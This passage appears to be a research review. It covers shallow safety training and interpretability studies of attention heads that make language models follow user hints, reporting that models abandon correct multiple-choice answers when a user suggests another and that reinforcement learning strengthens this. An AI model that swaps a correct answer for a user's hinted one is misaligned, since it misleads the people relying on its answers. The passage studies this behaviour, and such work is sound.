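Shallow safety training is still a problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes it as a known property of today's models. Its method trains models to assess the request before they answer, which spreads the effect of training over more tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowers the log-probability of unsafe text. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its method increased this reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. Models also seem able to recognize harm late in a reply. According to *Any-Depth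 Alignment* (2025), a clear signal of harm appears when experimenters insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply.

None of this can explain why models ignore a system prompt that asks for JSON or the present tense. Those instructions don't ask the model to refuse anything, and it has to follow most of them throughout the reply.

A third explanation is that models generally tend to follow hints from users. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt includes a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three of the five models tested, resetting eight attention heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers.

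These heads exist before a model becomes an assistant. Training a base Llama model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained such hints, made it follow hints in conversation as often as a fully fine-tuned model. The final stage of reinforcement learning made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. The same heads might also make a user's instruction more influential, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test conflicts with a system prompt.

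Researchers swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between models from before and after reinforcement learning, leaving everything else in place. This moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's sensitivity to hints. Training had therefore changed behaviour largely by changing where these layers attend, which is consistent with the gain view of how a user's text becomes more influential. But adding a single direction to the base model's activations made it follow hints at least as often as the fine-tuned model (87% of the time, compared with 78%), so an offset is also enough to produce the behaviour.

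Reducing attention to the user's text is a crude remedy because it can also discard useful information. In Gemma 2 2B, multiplying attention to the hint by 0.1 removed 75% of the wrong answers caused by hints, but also 76% of the improvement from correct hints.
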